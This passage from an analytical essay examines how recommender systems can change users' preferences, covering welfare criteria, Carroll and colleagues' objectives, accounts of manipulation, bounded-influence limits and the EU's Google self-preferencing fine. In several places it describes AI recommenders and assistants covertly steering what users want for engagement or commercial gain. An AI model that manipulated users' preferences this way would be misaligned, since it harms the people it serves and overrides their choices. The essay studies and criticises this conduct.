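Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* never produces cycles. If it ranks x above y and y above z, it cannot rank z above x, even when the person's choices are otherwise quite erratic. They also prove that no other criterion can rank more pairs of options without sometimes overruling a choice that the analyst considers relevant. When people's choices are fully consistent, P* gives the same results as ordinary revealed preference.

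P* does not rank the two feeds, because each is sometimes chosen over the other. When both are available, a listener chooses a month of S with the old tastes and a month of N with the new ones, so neither S P* N nor N P* S holds.

An analyst could get a verdict by excluding one of the choices. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, would allow this only if the excluded choice depended on a misunderstanding. He gives the example of Norma, who prefers apples to pears but chooses a box of pears because she thinks it contains bananas. Her choice of box is a mistake, but there is nothing wrong with her taste in fruit. Similarly, if the listener had rejected N only because they thought it was full of adverts, we could disregard that choice, and N would win. If false claims about the musicians had won them over to N, we could disregard the later choice, and S would win. But in the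 original example the listener is well informed both times, so both choices count.

Another possibility is to treat the new taste as part of the option. Bernheim and Rangel do this with hunger, because being hungry changes what it is like to eat a meal. An acquired taste likewise changes what it is like to hear a song. The two options then become "S with the old tastes" and "N with the new tastes". But the listener may still choose the first when asked beforehand and the second when asked afterwards, so this may not remove the conflict.

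P* also leaves conflicts within one evening unresolved. At nine o'clock, a viewer may want to stop watching at eleven, but at eleven they choose another video. Bernheim and Rangel note that some people would trust the earlier choice, because the viewer made it away from temptation, while others would trust the later one, because people properly appreciate a pleasure only in the moment. We cannot tell from a record of choices which view is right. In their model of the two selves, Kleinberg and colleagues give no weight to the impulse, which in effect excludes the later choice.

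### Whether there is a true preference to find

Bernheim rejects the standard assumption that stable, coherent preferences govern people's judgements. He shares the view that people construct an overall judgement only when they need one, and adds that they may weigh their separate feelings differently each time. If so, when a listener's choices conflict, there may be no true preference behind them for an economist to recover.

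*On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma, 2021) presents a dilemma for economists who try to recover people's true preferences from inconsistent choices. If true preferences exist in people's minds, then every inconsistent choice must go against the person's own better judgement, which is psychologically implausible. If they are only the preferences people would have under ideal conditions, they may reveal little about what people want now. For example, somebody who knew all publicly available information might have no desire to read or learn, but it doesn't follow that an ignorant person has no interest in learning.

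It is difficult to judge the two feeds by what an ideally informed listener would want, because someone who already knew all the music in the world might find both tedious.

Thoma defends Bernheim and Rangel's criterion against this objection because, on Bernheim's later interpretation, it does not require a hidden, consistent ranking. The criterion relies on the choices people actually make, except for clear mistakes, and allows for comparisons that have no answer. Relying on those choices can also be justified as a way to respect people's autonomy, even if they are sometimes wrong about what is good for them. I find this more convincing than the search for a true preference, but it does not help a platform choose between S and N.

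### Counting opportunities

The economist Robert Sugden avoids the question of which preferences to satisfy. *The Opportunity Criterion* (Sugden 2004) starts from the idea that opportunity and responsibility have moral value, whether or not people's preferences are coherent. According to Thoma, the criterion counts people as better off whenever they keep all their previous options and gain at least one more. It therefore ranks sets of options rather than the options themselves.

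A service that lets the listener switch between S and N does better by this criterion than one that offers only S or only N. This is true under both the old and the new tastes, so nobody has to decide which are authentic. The criterion is therefore most useful for judging whether users should have a choice of feeds.

A standard that counts only which options are available cannot compare a service that offers only S with one that offers only N, since neither set of options contains the other. It is also of little use for judging rankings. When a service moves a song from first place to five-hundredth, the song is still in the catalogue and the listener can still search for it, so by this standard the listener has lost nothing. To count this as a loss, we would have to say that a song few people will ever find is not a real opportunity, and then decide how far down the list that starts.

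More options can also lead to a worse result. Suppose the listener gets bored with each feed after a month and pays £1 to switch to the other one. After a year they have paid £12 and may regret every switch. Sugden (2007), in *The value of opportunities over time when preferences are unstable*, accepts this consequence and argues that the opportunity to take a series of individually reasonable actions has value even if the series ends in a clear loss.

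Christian Schubert objected that people may legitimately want to restrict their future opportunities to develop themselves. Sugden replies in *Opportunity and Preference Learning* that a responsible agent, as he describes one, can still pursue self-development, and that Schubert overestimates how often people want to constrain themselves. This wish does not seem rare among phone users, since most of Allcott and colleagues' participants who could limit their own screen time did so. But offering people optional limits also gives them more options.

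### Asking people how they feel

Measuring well-being seems to avoid the conflict. Researchers could ask listeners how happy or satisfied they are with each feed and choose the feed with the higher average score. Supporters argue that people usually know how they feel and are willing to say so, and that their answers describe their experience more directly than their choices do. These answers could be especially useful when people keep choosing something that makes them miserable.

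Bernheim objects that answering a survey is a different task from making a choice. In one example, Norma is at a party and says that wine would make her happier than soda, but she chooses soda because she has to drive home. Her answer leaves out something that matters to her. Her answer to a broader question about life satisfaction might include it, but she would still have to decide how much weight to give each part of her life. Those weights may depend on what the word "satisfaction" suggests to her. If she associates it with completing difficult tasks, she may give too much weight to achievement.

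Researchers can instead message people at random moments and ask how they feel right then. This avoids asking for an overall judgement, but it does not show how to add the moments up. A listener might feel slightly bored during a month of difficult music and enjoy the following year more because of it. Whether the listener is better off overall depends on how much weight the later enjoyment gets.

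Changing tastes make the problem worse because a listener may report the same satisfaction before and after their tastes change, as with the cheaper music catalogue. Something similar happened in the experiment on X, where the algorithm changed users' political opinions but not their life satisfaction. Judged by life satisfaction, the algorithm neither helped nor harmed them. A user who minded having their opinions changed would probably say that life satisfaction was the wrong thing to measure.

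Bernheim still finds such answers useful as evidence of what people would choose if they were well informed. Used this way, they can help to apply a criterion based on choice, but cannot replace it.

### Eight objectives for a system that changes its users

A recommender that plans ahead needs a rule for scoring the whole sequence of what happens to a user. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules. In the table, I apply each rule to the two feeds, assuming that the listener's tastes stay the same without the system and that N changes them permanently after the first month.

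| Objective | Preferences that score each month | Feed it favours |
|---|---|---|
| **Real-time reward** | Those the user has that month | N, if the system looks more than four months ahead |
| **Final reward** | Those the user ends up with | N |
| **Initial reward** | Those the user starts with | S |
| **Natural shifts reward** | Those the user would have had without the system | S |
| **Constrained real-time reward** | Those the user has that month, but the system must not alter how they develop | S |
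| **Myopic reward** | Those the user has now, for the next step only | S |
| **Privileged reward** | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer |
| **ParetoUD** | All those the user could come to have, each of which must favour the system over inaction | Depends on what inaction means |

Under real-time reward, S earns 10n over n months and N earns 4 + 12(n − 1), so the two are equal at four months and N is ahead after that. Final reward favors N even more, because it scores the first month by the listener's final preferences, which raises that month's score from 4 to 12. Both objectives can therefore reward the system for changing the listener's preferences.

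Initial reward removes the direct incentive to change users' preferences but risks lock-in. Natural shifts reward is meant to avoid lock-in by allowing for changes that would have happened anyway. The earlier simulation of users on a circle used a version of this approach when it scored items by the tastes users would have developed with random recommendations. Natural shifts reward doesn't account for the possibility that a system could help people develop better preferences than they would have developed without it.

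Constrained real-time reward rules out influence directly, but almost anything a recommender does may have some effect on users' tastes, so the constraint may prevent it from doing anything. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, inaction is the only strategy that satisfies this objective. Myopic reward makes the system less capable, and it can still favour influence that raises reward immediately, as with clickbait. Privileged reward works well if the designer has picked the right preferences, but it doesn't help the designer decide which preferences those are.

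ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires that for every set of preferences θ that the user could come to have:

expected value of the system, judged by θ ≥ expected value of inaction, judged by θ

Among the strategies that pass, the system chooses one that cannot be improved for one set of preferences without becoming worse for another. This allows influence that the user would welcome under every possible set of preferences, such as useful teaching.

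The result depends on what happens if the system does nothing. Suppose users would then get a plain list of new releases, worth 6 by the old tastes and 4 by the new. S passes because it is worth 10 by the old tastes and 5 by the new, but N fails because it is worth only 4 by the old. Now suppose they would get a good radio station instead, worth 6 by the old tastes and 8 by the new. S fails by the new tastes and N by the old, so the service should recommend neither. For a real platform, the right comparison is often unclear. Even a chronological feed may not be neutral. On X, for example, it included accounts that people had followed because of the algorithm.

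Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either make only clear improvements, which often means doing nothing, or make contestable judgements about which influence is acceptable. More data would not remove this choice, since their analysis already assumes that the designer knows everyone's preferences and how they change. They also point out that the same table of values can describe very different cases. Feed N might teach somebody to love string quartets, or it might draw them into the following of an extremist band, and most people would judge these differently.

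They are still cautiously optimistic that it may be possible to build systems that make acceptable decisions without settling what would be best, since people manage to help their friends and children without a complete theory of how to treat someone whose preferences will change.

### The reluctant poet

In most of the examples so far, people like the change once it has happened. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which the person would dislike it. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, although his AI assistant could motivate him to start. If he did become a poet, he would hate the life.

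An assistant that follows Derek's initial preferences pushes him to become a poet and then keeps him a poet, though he now values every further step at −10. The natural shifts objective leads to the same behaviour, because without the assistant Derek would never have become a poet and would still have the ambition to be one. Both objectives are meant to discourage unwanted influence, but here they reward the assistant for changing Derek into someone who objects to the result.

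Someone might ask a film recommendation service to turn them into a serious critic, and find after two years that they notice every fault and enjoy almost nothing. The service succeeded if we judge it by their original preferences, but it made them worse off if we judge it by their enjoyment.

I don't think the poet's later unhappiness is enough reason to discount his ambition. Enjoyment was never his reason for wanting to be a poet, and many people accept unhappiness for the sake of work they think worthwhile. But it is hard to defend an assistant that keeps encouraging him for decades after he has stopped caring about poetry. This suggests that an old preference may justify starting a change without justifying its continuation, a distinction we cannot make if we judge by a single fixed set of preferences.

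### A missing theory of welfare

Researchers who study recommender systems rarely say which of these criteria they use. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue that the field lacks a coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related. They describe a common justification for recommenders, which is that they improve welfare by estimating people's preferences and using them to find good items. This assumes that people are better off when they get what they prefer. Khosrowi and Beck argue that the justification relies on economic theories that decades of work in philosophy and the behavioural sciences have undermined. They also question whether recommenders have real information about the preferences that matter for welfare, and call for an interdisciplinary research programme to provide better foundations.

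*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) illustrates the problem with treating preferences as fixed. The study tests recommenders on 250 simulated residents of a city over 60 days. It is more careful about welfare than most such research, because it compares an ordinary recommender with ones that hold back suggestions unlikely to benefit the user. It measures success against an "oracle" that has each resident's "true preference vector", a list of numbers for things like the value of their time and their taste for different kinds of leisure. The recommender learns from the residents for 59 days before the final test. If its suggestions during that time had changed what residents wanted, each person would have two vectors, and the researchers would have to decide which to treat as true.

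The criticism applies to some researchers more than others. Kleinberg and colleagues state that they count the considered self's preferences, and Anwar and colleagues separate what an item gives the user from what makes it tempting. Both groups explain how choice relates to welfare, even if we disagree with their answers. But neither model allows recommendations to change what users value, so a platform could not use either model to choose between S and N. The objection therefore seems strongest for preferences that a recommender has helped to shape. Better data on choices cannot resolve it, because the disagreement is about what choices show.

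### Small changes and large ones

In many ordinary cases, preferences may change too little to affect the welfare judgment. Bernheim and Rangel show that their criterion gets closer to the standard one as inconsistencies in choice become smaller. Large changes are harder to assess. *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026) examines how endogenous preferences complicate judgments about the welfare effects of large-scale interventions, such as those that concern environmental economists.

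The two feeds show why the size of a change matters. Suppose that N moves the listener's tastes only part of the way from old to new, by a fraction s. Judged by the changed tastes, S is then worth 10 − 5s and N is worth 4 + 8s. If s is below 6/13, or about 46 per cent, the changed tastes favour S, as the old tastes do, so there is no need to choose which tastes should count. If s is above 6/13, the changed tastes favour N and the old tastes still favour S.

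Dividing a large change into small steps and assessing each one separately can make the change look almost harmless. Suppose the service replaces S with N over ten months, a tenth of the feed at a time, and the listener's tastes move a tenth of the way each month. An analyst values each month's replacement using the listener's tastes at the start of that month. The first replacement is a loss of 0.6, the second is a loss of 0.47, and from the sixth month onwards the replacements count as gains. The total over ten months is a loss of only 0.15.

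| Tastes used to judge the change from S to N | Total effect |
|---|---|
| **The old tastes throughout** | −6 |
| **The tastes at the start of each month** | −0.15 |
| **The tastes at the end of each month** | +1.15 |
| **The new tastes throughout** | +7 |

If the analyst uses the listener's tastes at the end of each month, the total becomes a gain of 1.15. Whether the change was good for the listener then depends on when the survey is taken. Platforms usually test their systems through a long series of small experiments, so each test could be reasonable even though the series as a whole had no clear meaning.

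Large platforms can also change the preferences of almost everyone at once. If one listener's tastes change, researchers can ask similar listeners what they think of the result. But there may be nobody with the old tastes left to ask after a whole generation's tastes change, and musicians may have stopped making music that suited those tastes.

### What a partial ranking can still rule out

A criterion that cannot rank S and N can still be useful, because platforms choose from far more than two designs. Bernheim gives the example of someone who will accept anything from $3 to $5 for an object, depending on how the choice is presented. We can say that owning the object benefits them by between $3 and $5, but not exactly how much. Likewise, if a feed is worth £3 a month by a listener's old tastes and £5 by their new ones, a subscription at £2 is good for them and one at £6 is bad, whichever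 tastes we use.

Now suppose that the music service has three more designs to consider.

| | By the old tastes | By the new tastes |
|---|---|---|
| **Feed S** | 10 | 5 |
| **Feed N** | 4 | 12 |
| **A mixture of the two** | 8 | 9 |
| **S with paid promotions** | 7 | 4 |
| **The same ten songs every day** | 3 | 3 |

By either set of tastes, S is better than the version with paid promotions, and the ten songs rank last among the five designs. We can therefore reject those two designs without deciding which tastes should count. The paid promotions are steering by either standard, so a platform cannot excuse every commercially biased ranking by pointing out that preferences change. Such changes do make it harder to judge a ranking that the user has come to like.

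The mixture remains an option, and its largest possible shortfall is smaller than that of S or N, which a strict ranking does not show. If the old tastes should count, it falls short of the best feed for those tastes by 2, and if the new ones should, by 3. S could fall short by 7 and N by 6. A designer who does not know which tastes should count might sensibly choose the mixture, although that choice again assumes the two scales are comparable.

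The main threat to this approach is that too many sets of tastes could each block a design's rejection. Suppose the service could, with enough effort, make somebody love hearing the same ten songs every day. ParetoUD counts that possible person's preferences, so the two sets of tastes in the table are no longer enough to reject the ten songs. As a platform gains more power to change its users, fewer designs would be rejected by everyone those users might become.

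We can limit the veto to tastes that the designs being compared would produce, or to tastes that people acquire without deception. Either restriction makes more comparisons possible, but it also requires us to judge which changes in a person's tastes deserve respect.

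## When influence on preferences is acceptable

Two listeners come to love the same anonymous background music. One chose it to help with concentration and grew fond of it. The other heard it for months because the service paid less in royalties for it. A criterion based only on their tastes before and after the change must treat the two cases alike, but many people would object only to the second because of how the change came about.

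### Preferences about preferences

A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have, now or in the future. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) consider meta-preferences essential to any ethics of preference change. Someone who enjoys trashy films but wishes they didn't has a meta-preference against enjoying them. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) point out that people with a guilty pleasure don't necessarily want to lose it. They use a separate term, conative preference, for a wish about one's future tastes, such as one author's wish to like mushrooms.

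A preference-change preference is a preference about how one's preferences are changed. A pop fan who would like to enjoy jazz may be glad if a friend explains a record to them, but may object if a service quietly phases out pop until they hear only jazz.

Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one. For example, a faint wish to be an opera lover is a poor reason to fill someone's evenings with opera. They also note that theories of what people would want under ideal conditions already depend on meta-preferences. Most of these theories assume calm reflection, but some people feel that their true preferences emerge when they are emotional.

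### Persuasion, education, habituation and manipulation

| | How it changes what a person wants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Rational persuasion** | It offers reasons that the person can assess | A critic explains why a jazz solo is inventive |
| **Education** | It builds knowledge and skills that the person uses to make new judgements | A course teaches listeners to follow the harmony |
| **Habituation** | Repetition makes something more enjoyable, with or without a reason | Jazz plays in the kitchen every evening |
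| **Manipulation** | Philosophers disagree, but trickery and pressure are typical methods | An app falsely tells a listener that all their friends have switched to jazz |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) describes three main accounts of manipulation: as influence that bypasses the target's reason, as trickery that puts them in a faulty state of mind, and as pressure that falls short of coercion. Each account has trouble with some cases. For example, nagging involves no trick, and a graphic film about the dangers of smoking works on the emotions without obviously manipulating anyone.

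The smoking film is relevant here because music recommenders probably change taste in large part through habituation. Hearing a song for the tenth time doesn't give anyone a reason to like it. If every non-rational influence were manipulative, ordinary radio would be manipulative too. Whether an influence is acceptable seems to depend on whether the person chose the process. Franklin and colleagues accept self-chosen processes such as learning and planning one's own character, but not induced addiction.

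In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest four questions to ask about a system: whether it has an incentive to change people, whether it acts on that incentive systematically rather than by accident, whether people are unaware of the influence, and whether it harms them. They regard influence as persuasion when the person knows about it and meaningfully assents, and as coercion when the person knows but does not assent, which limits manipulation to covert influence.

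### The argument from permission

Ashton and Franklin argue that a recommender cannot avoid manipulating people unless it takes account of their meta-preferences. Their case rests on three premises:

1. People care how their preferences change, as well as what they change to.
2. Recommenders cause some changes that users have not permitted.
3. A recommender should avoid changing users' preferences without permission.

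A recommender should therefore avoid those changes, even if users end up satisfied. This includes accidental side effects as well as changes that the system has an incentive to make.

Ashton and Franklin support the first premise with examples rather than survey evidence. The premise is plausible for large changes, since few people would be indifferent to how they acquired a religion or a gambling habit. It is less clear whether many users would mind a small shift in their taste in music.

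The second premise depends on what counts as permission. If users must explicitly agree to each change, hardly any change qualifies, and even coming to like a song after hearing it three times would not. If it is enough that users would agree if asked, the platform has to guess their answer and has an interest in guessing yes. A reasonable middle position is that a request or a setting permits the changes an ordinary user would expect to follow from it.

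The third premise is more plausible as a strong reason than as an absolute rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to return, and whose friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. Many people would think the friend was justified, though they would prefer that he had found another way.

Avoiding unwanted changes may not be enough. Ashton and Franklin add that it is also bad for a recommender to prevent people from developing tastes they want. For example, if a listener wants to learn to like jazz, a service that never plays it keeps their taste unchanged against their wishes.

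### Four feeds

A listener who opens a playlist of unfamiliar music has asked the service to widen their taste, perhaps to include Malian guitar. That request does not obviously allow the service to steer their taste toward whichever catalogue has the lowest royalties. Mentioning commercial considerations on a help page changes little if few listeners read it.

Somebody who asks for a feed of Spanish videos may hope to end up enjoying Spanish comedy. In that case, a feed that left their tastes unchanged would have failed. Carroll and colleagues (2023) make a similar point about software that chooses the order of maths exercises, which would be useless if it were not meant to change what students believe. But a learner who wants to be changed in this way has not agreed to every method of doing it. If they miss a day, for example, the app might send a message saying that they have let their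 teacher down. Some learners would welcome a guilt trip and others would hate it, and the app cannot infer which from their wish to learn Spanish.

A viewer watches a few clips of people winning large bets, the feed shows more, and a month later the viewer wants to bet. They never asked for this change. If the clips leave out losses, they also mislead the viewer about the odds. The case is harder if the viewer says they want to become a gambler. Their permission may be sincere, but addiction could leave them unable to withdraw it. Carroll and colleagues (2023) accept that it may be unethical to respect some meta-preferences, and the wish to become a gambler looks like one of them.

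**Political content.** Each post may be openly persuasive, but readers don't see how the platform selected the posts, and a one-sided selection can change opinions even if every post is honest. People who follow politics have agreed to encounter arguments, but have hardly agreed to let a company choose which side they end up on. However, a committed partisan may want never to change their mind, and a feed designed to follow this wish would keep good evidence from them. One user's permission also cannot settle whether the influence is acceptable, because other citizens have to live with the results of elections.

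Political rankings need users' permission even when they are well meant. Stray and colleagues altered feeds to reduce hostility, but the people affected had chosen to install a browser extension. A platform that applied the same ranking to everyone could not use that choice as a justification.

### Objections to relying on permission

Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could change users' meta-preferences first and then change their ordinary preferences with permission. The gambling feed could first show interviews in which admired people describe taking risks as courageous, then ask for the viewer's permission once the viewer agreed with them.

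One reply is that meta-preferences are more stable than other preferences. In Ashton and Franklin's example, passing a fast-food restaurant may change what somebody wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. But a feed may have years to influence somebody, rather than the few seconds a restaurant has with a passer-by. Ashton and Franklin say it is unknown how easily a recommender could shift meta-preferences.

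It helps to ask users early, before the feed has had much influence on them. Carroll and colleagues (2023) suggest that platforms could also ask users whether they approve of a change in their preferences after it has happened. For example, Meta could ask people how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month and take the answer into account when ranking posts. They acknowledge that some of these wishes conflict directly with platforms' interests. A company that profits from the time people spend has a reason to word the question badly, or to ask it after an enjoyable session.

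Users also cannot give informed consent to changes they do not foresee. Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender that could predict an item's likely effect on users could ask for their consent before showing it, much as film ratings warn people about content. However, a film rating describes the film and does not predict what viewers will want afterwards. The effect of one video on one person's tastes is probably too small to predict, and few people would answer a question before every video.

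Some changes in preferences are hard to understand in advance, even with a perfect prediction. A person who does not yet love opera cannot fully know what loving it would be like. But people agree to such changes when they enrol on a course. They know roughly how the course will change them, and they can usually leave.

A recommender could offer something similar by showing users the preferences it has inferred. In Ashton and Franklin's example, a system infers a taste for 1970s musicals, and the user can reply that this does not match their broader preferences. This check works well against mistaken inferences, but less well if the feed has already made the user fond of musicals, because they will then sincerely confirm the taste.

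### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

If manipulation had to be covert, a platform could avoid it by explaining its ranking. Some definitions still include covertness. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for instance, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering users towards an objective hidden from them. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness only as a good proxy for manipulation, one that can sometimes mislead.

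Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that some manipulation is completely open. One of his examples is Marianne, a moderate Republican who believes that Twitter's algorithm favours emotional posts and knows that the radicals she follows are trying to provoke her. She still comes away more resentful of the media and the Left. If manipulation had to be hidden, her awareness would mean that nobody had manipulated her. Klenk objects that this requirement makes manipulation depend on whether the victim notices, when it should depend on what the manipulator does, and that it encourages governments to educate users instead of restraining those who influence them.

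Marianne's case is also a problem for the classification by Carroll and colleagues. She knows about the influence and does not assent to it, which would make it coercion, but she is free to close the app.

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and does not care whether the chosen method reveals any reasons for it. A recommender that maximises watch time seems to fit this description, because it would choose the same video whether or not the video gave the viewer a good reason to watch. But the definition is broad enough to include parents who get small children to behave without explaining why, and Klenk suspects that manipulation is often permissible in such cases. Calling a feed manipulative in this sense is therefore not enough to show that its influence is wrong.

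The argument from permission does not require a settled definition. Marianne knows what the feed is doing to her and has not agreed to it, which is enough for an objection under the third premise.

### Limits measured against a baseline

Users who cannot foresee each change in their preferences might still agree to a limit on how much a feed changes them. In a method proposed by Carroll and colleagues (2022), the designer lists some preferences that seem safe for users to have or develop, and training penalises the recommender for moving users away from them. The designer does not have to say which changes are good. In their simulation, the safe preferences are those users started with and those they would have developed with random recommendations.

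The researchers measure the distance by valuing the items a user chose under both the preferences the recommender produced and the safe ones. If a listener's songs are worth 9 under the new taste and 4 under the safe one, the distance is 5. The table shows how the penalty changed the long-horizon recommender in the earlier simulation.

| Preferences used to score the items | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
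|---|---|---|
| **Those the user had at the time** | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| **Those the user started with** | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| **Those the user would have developed with random recommendations** | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Engagement, in the top row, fell by about 30 per cent. The other two scores rose a great deal, but the training rewarded them directly, so their rise shows that the penalty works as designed, not that users were better off. More encouragingly, the method worked almost as well when the recommender learned from a model of users built only from their past choices, with the three scores summing to 15.52 compared with 16.05. That model relies on an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, which might be wrong for real people.

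Ashton and Franklin object that some users welcome a change that a random recommender would never have caused. Penalising such changes would discourage the Spanish feed from doing what the learner asked. Carroll and colleagues (2022) accept that any list of safe changes will be incomplete and that their method will penalise some harmless recommenders.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a fixed limit, which they call bounded influence. It compares the preferences a person is expected to have under the tested system with those expected under a baseline:

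gap at time t = distance(expected preferences under the system, expected preferences under the baseline)

The gap may never exceed a cap (δ), and the sum of the gaps over the whole period may not exceed a budget (B). Kanwal and Tran leave others to choose the values of δ and B, the measure of distance and the baseline.

For example, suppose a listener divides their preference equally between jazz and pop, or 50/50. After four months with a plain list of new releases, the baseline, the split would be 60/40. With the tested feed it would be 80/20. A simple measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the shares:

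½ × (|0.8 − 0.6| + |0.2 − 0.4|) = 0.2

A fifth of the listener's preference is in a different genre than it would be under the baseline, which would exceed a cap of 0.1. If the gap grew by 0.05 a month, it passed that cap in the third month, and the four monthly gaps (0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2) add up to 0.5, which would also exceed a total budget of 0.4.

With another baseline, the same feed can pass.

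| Baseline | Jazz/pop split after four months | Distance from the tested feed | Within the cap of 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The listener's original taste** | 50/50 | 0.30 | No |
| **A plain list of new releases** | 60/40 | 0.20 | No |
| **A jazz teacher's choices** | 75/25 | 0.05 | Yes |
| **A competitor's recommender** | 85/15 | 0.05 | Yes |

The limit can also penalise a feed for changing somebody too little. A feed that moved the listener only from 50/50 to 45/55 would be 0.15 away from the list of new releases and would breach the cap.

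The cap has other weaknesses. The distance ignores what the preferences are about. If the baseline left a viewer's interest in gambling at 1 per cent of their preferences, a feed that raised it to 9 per cent would pass, with a distance of 0.08. Comparing expected preferences can also hide large changes. Suppose another feed had an even chance of taking the listener to 100/0 or to 20/80. The expected split would be 60/40, the same as for the list of new releases, so the measured gap would be zero. The cap also treats a gap that opened overnight the same as one that took a year, although Kanwal and Tran present the cap as a limit on the speed of change.

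### Choosing the baseline

"No recommender" is hard to define. Carroll and colleagues (2023) list random recommendations, a reverse chronological feed, a competitor's recommender and no platform at all as possible baselines. Kanwal and Tran say the right choice depends on context, and an educational system might be compared with a human tutor. They also warn that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable if people's preferences are already developing in a harmful direction, as with addiction. A strict limit would then prevent a system from helping someone want to gamble less.

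*A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (Cen, Mądry and Shah, 2023) applies a similar idea to regulation. It would require a platform's feed to stay close to a baseline that reflects the user's own choices, such as a chronological feed of the accounts they follow. The test compares the information in the two feeds and its likely effect on the user's decisions, not on the user's tastes. An auditor could apply the test without seeing the algorithm's code or users' private data.

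An advantage of this baseline is that neither a regulator nor the platform decides what content is good. But Cen and colleagues acknowledge that if a user follows conspiracy theorists, the filtered feed will generally have to contain conspiracy theories too. If a platform's algorithm has influenced whom the user follows, as seems to have happened on X, the platform could also pass the test by staying close to a baseline that its own earlier recommendations shaped.

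A chronological feed is not neutral, because it favours people who post often. Suppose a user follows 20 accounts. If 19 of them post once a day and the other posts 19 times, that one account fills half of the feed, even if it is the user's least favourite. The other accounts then have a reason to post more too.

Any rule for filling a limited space favours some items, and if exposure changes tastes, it also favours some tastes. This is true even of random selection. Choosing posts at random favours, on average, the accounts that post most. Choosing an account at random and then one of its posts would give each account an equal share of the feed, but this favours accounts that the user barely remembers following. A random selection from a music catalogue favours whichever genre has the most tracks.

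A recommender system has to rank items somehow, but that does not make every ranking equally acceptable. Some defenders of nudges argue that if people must present a choice in one way or another, picking the presentation deliberately is not manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a man on a crowded underground train on his way to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but that does not entitle him to push a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. Similarly, a music service has to play something first, but it is not entitled to choose songs in order to make its listeners' tastes cheaper to satisfy.

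## Remedies for commercially biased ranking

A government that wants to stop a platform from ranking items against its users' interests can forbid the bias, make the platform disclose it, separate the recommender from the business that profits from the bias, or make it easier for users to switch platforms. These remedies act on the platform's incentives, so they suit cases where users' tastes are settled and the main question is whether the platform will serve them.

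### Banning self-preferencing

The European Union has gone furthest in banning commercially biased ranking. Under Article 6(5) of its Digital Markets Act, a gatekeeper may not rank its own products and services more favourably than similar ones from other companies. It must also apply transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions to ranking.

Kirkwood's *The High Stakes Behind the EU's €890M Google DMA Fine* (2026) explains that the rule grew out of the Google Shopping case. The European Commission opened that case in 2010, and in 2017 it fined Google €2.42 billion for treating its own price-comparison service better than its rivals'. The Court of Justice later rejected Google's appeal. Because the case fell under general competition law, the Commission had to show that Google dominated the market and that its conduct could restrict competition. The Commission doesn't have to show either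 under the newer Digital Markets Act.

In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €460 million for favouring its own services in search results, including those for shopping, hotels, transport and sports, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). The rest of the €890 million concerned Google's app store. PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services* describes the test that the Commission applied to search:

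1. Google offers a service that is distinct from its search engine and displays it among or beside the results.
2. Other companies offer similar services, which also appear in the results.
3. Google treats its own service more favourably.

A box of results counts as a distinct service if, for example, it lets users who want to book a hotel filter and compare offers. In assessing favourable treatment, the Commission looked at a service's position, how often it appears, how much information it shows, whether it has pictures and what users can do with it. The Commission does not accept treatment as equal if rivals must become Google's business partners to get the same prominence and Google cannot justify this requirement.

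The Commission has to measure how prominently a service is displayed, but not whether this harms users. One of the nine services in the decision is a set of games, such as solitaire, that people can play on the results page. The Commission did not have to show that players would have been better off on another site. This approach saves it from working out what an unbiased ranking would look like, but also means that equal treatment may not help users.

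Google can comply with an equal-treatment requirement by giving rivals the same prominence or by removing its own interactive box. Suppose, using invented figures, a hotel search is worth 10 to a user with Google's box, 11 if rivals get boxes that are just as good, and 7 with no boxes. Removing the box would end the unequal treatment but leave the user worse off.

Google argues that something like this will happen. It says it will have to remove live prices and availability for hotels, flights and restaurants, according to PPC Land's *Google weighs appeal says 890 million euro EU fine kills search* (2026). Google's parent company, Alphabet, complained in its submission *DMA Public Consultation* (2025) that the Act had already made some of its services worse. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, and the order leaves it free to promote its rivals instead of removing this information.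 But ICLE, a law and economics research centre, raises a similar concern in a white paper, arguing that the Commission has moved from policing companies' conduct to prescribing product design.

The fine is probably a weak deterrent, because it came to about 0.13 per cent of Alphabet's annual turnover, when the Act allows up to 10 per cent. If non-compliance continues, the Commission can take a further decision to impose penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day, or about €49 million a day on Alphabet's 2025 figures. At the maximum rate, these penalties would exceed the original fine within ten days. Rivals can also sue. PPC Land mentions a Stockholm court's judgment for the payments company Klarna over comparison shopping, which cost Google 950 million pounds.

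Google had until 21 September 2026 to comply, counting from the date of the decision. The Commission had welcomed the changes Google was testing for free shopping, hotel and flight results as substantial progress, but it was still assessing them, along with changes to shopping adverts and sports results. On 30 September, Januschewsky (2026), in *Google Self-Preferencing*, reported that a carousel of travel adverts still appeared at the top of Google's results for things to do in Brussels. One search is not enough to show whether Google has complied. On the day of the decision, rail, airline and hospitality groups had already called how compliance would work in practice "the central issue" in CER's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026).

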